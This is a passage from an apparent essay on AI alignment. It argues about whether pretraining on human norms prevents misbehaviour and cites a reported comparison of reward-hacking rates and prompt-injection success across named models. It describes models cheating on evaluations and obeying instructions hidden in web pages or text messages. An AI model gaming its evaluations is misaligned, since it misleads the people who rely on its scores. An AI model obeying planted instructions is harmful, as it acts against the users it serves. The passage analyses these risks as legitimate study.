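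If so, pressure changes which of the model's concepts controls its action, and people already have remedies for that, such as realistic workloads, better review, and credit for honest reports of failure. Developers can easily try these. The resemblance to human conduct supports the general argument more than it reassures Maria, because humans also behave badly under pressure, as when a nurse falsifies a chart at the end of a double shift. The essay raises a deeper objection, that a system can model human norms without being bound by them, as an actor can play a saint. It answers that later training works because the model has absorbed those norms. That may explain why alignment training succeeds when it does, but it doesn't make the norms binding when breaking them raises the score.

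The most recent comparison suggests that "by default" is too strong. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for leading models across 25 scenarios (Albeu, *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*). According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places and that several open-weight models did badly.

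Low rates are therefore achievable, which supports the optimists. But all these models learned from vast amounts of human text, so pretraining alone can't explain why one cheats about eighty times as often as another. The developers' later choices presumably account for much of the difference. Gray Swan also tested instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a message. Those attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In Maria's house, such an instruction could arrive in a text message that appears to come from her neighbour, and the chance of the system obeying it would depend heavily on which company's model her daughter had bought.
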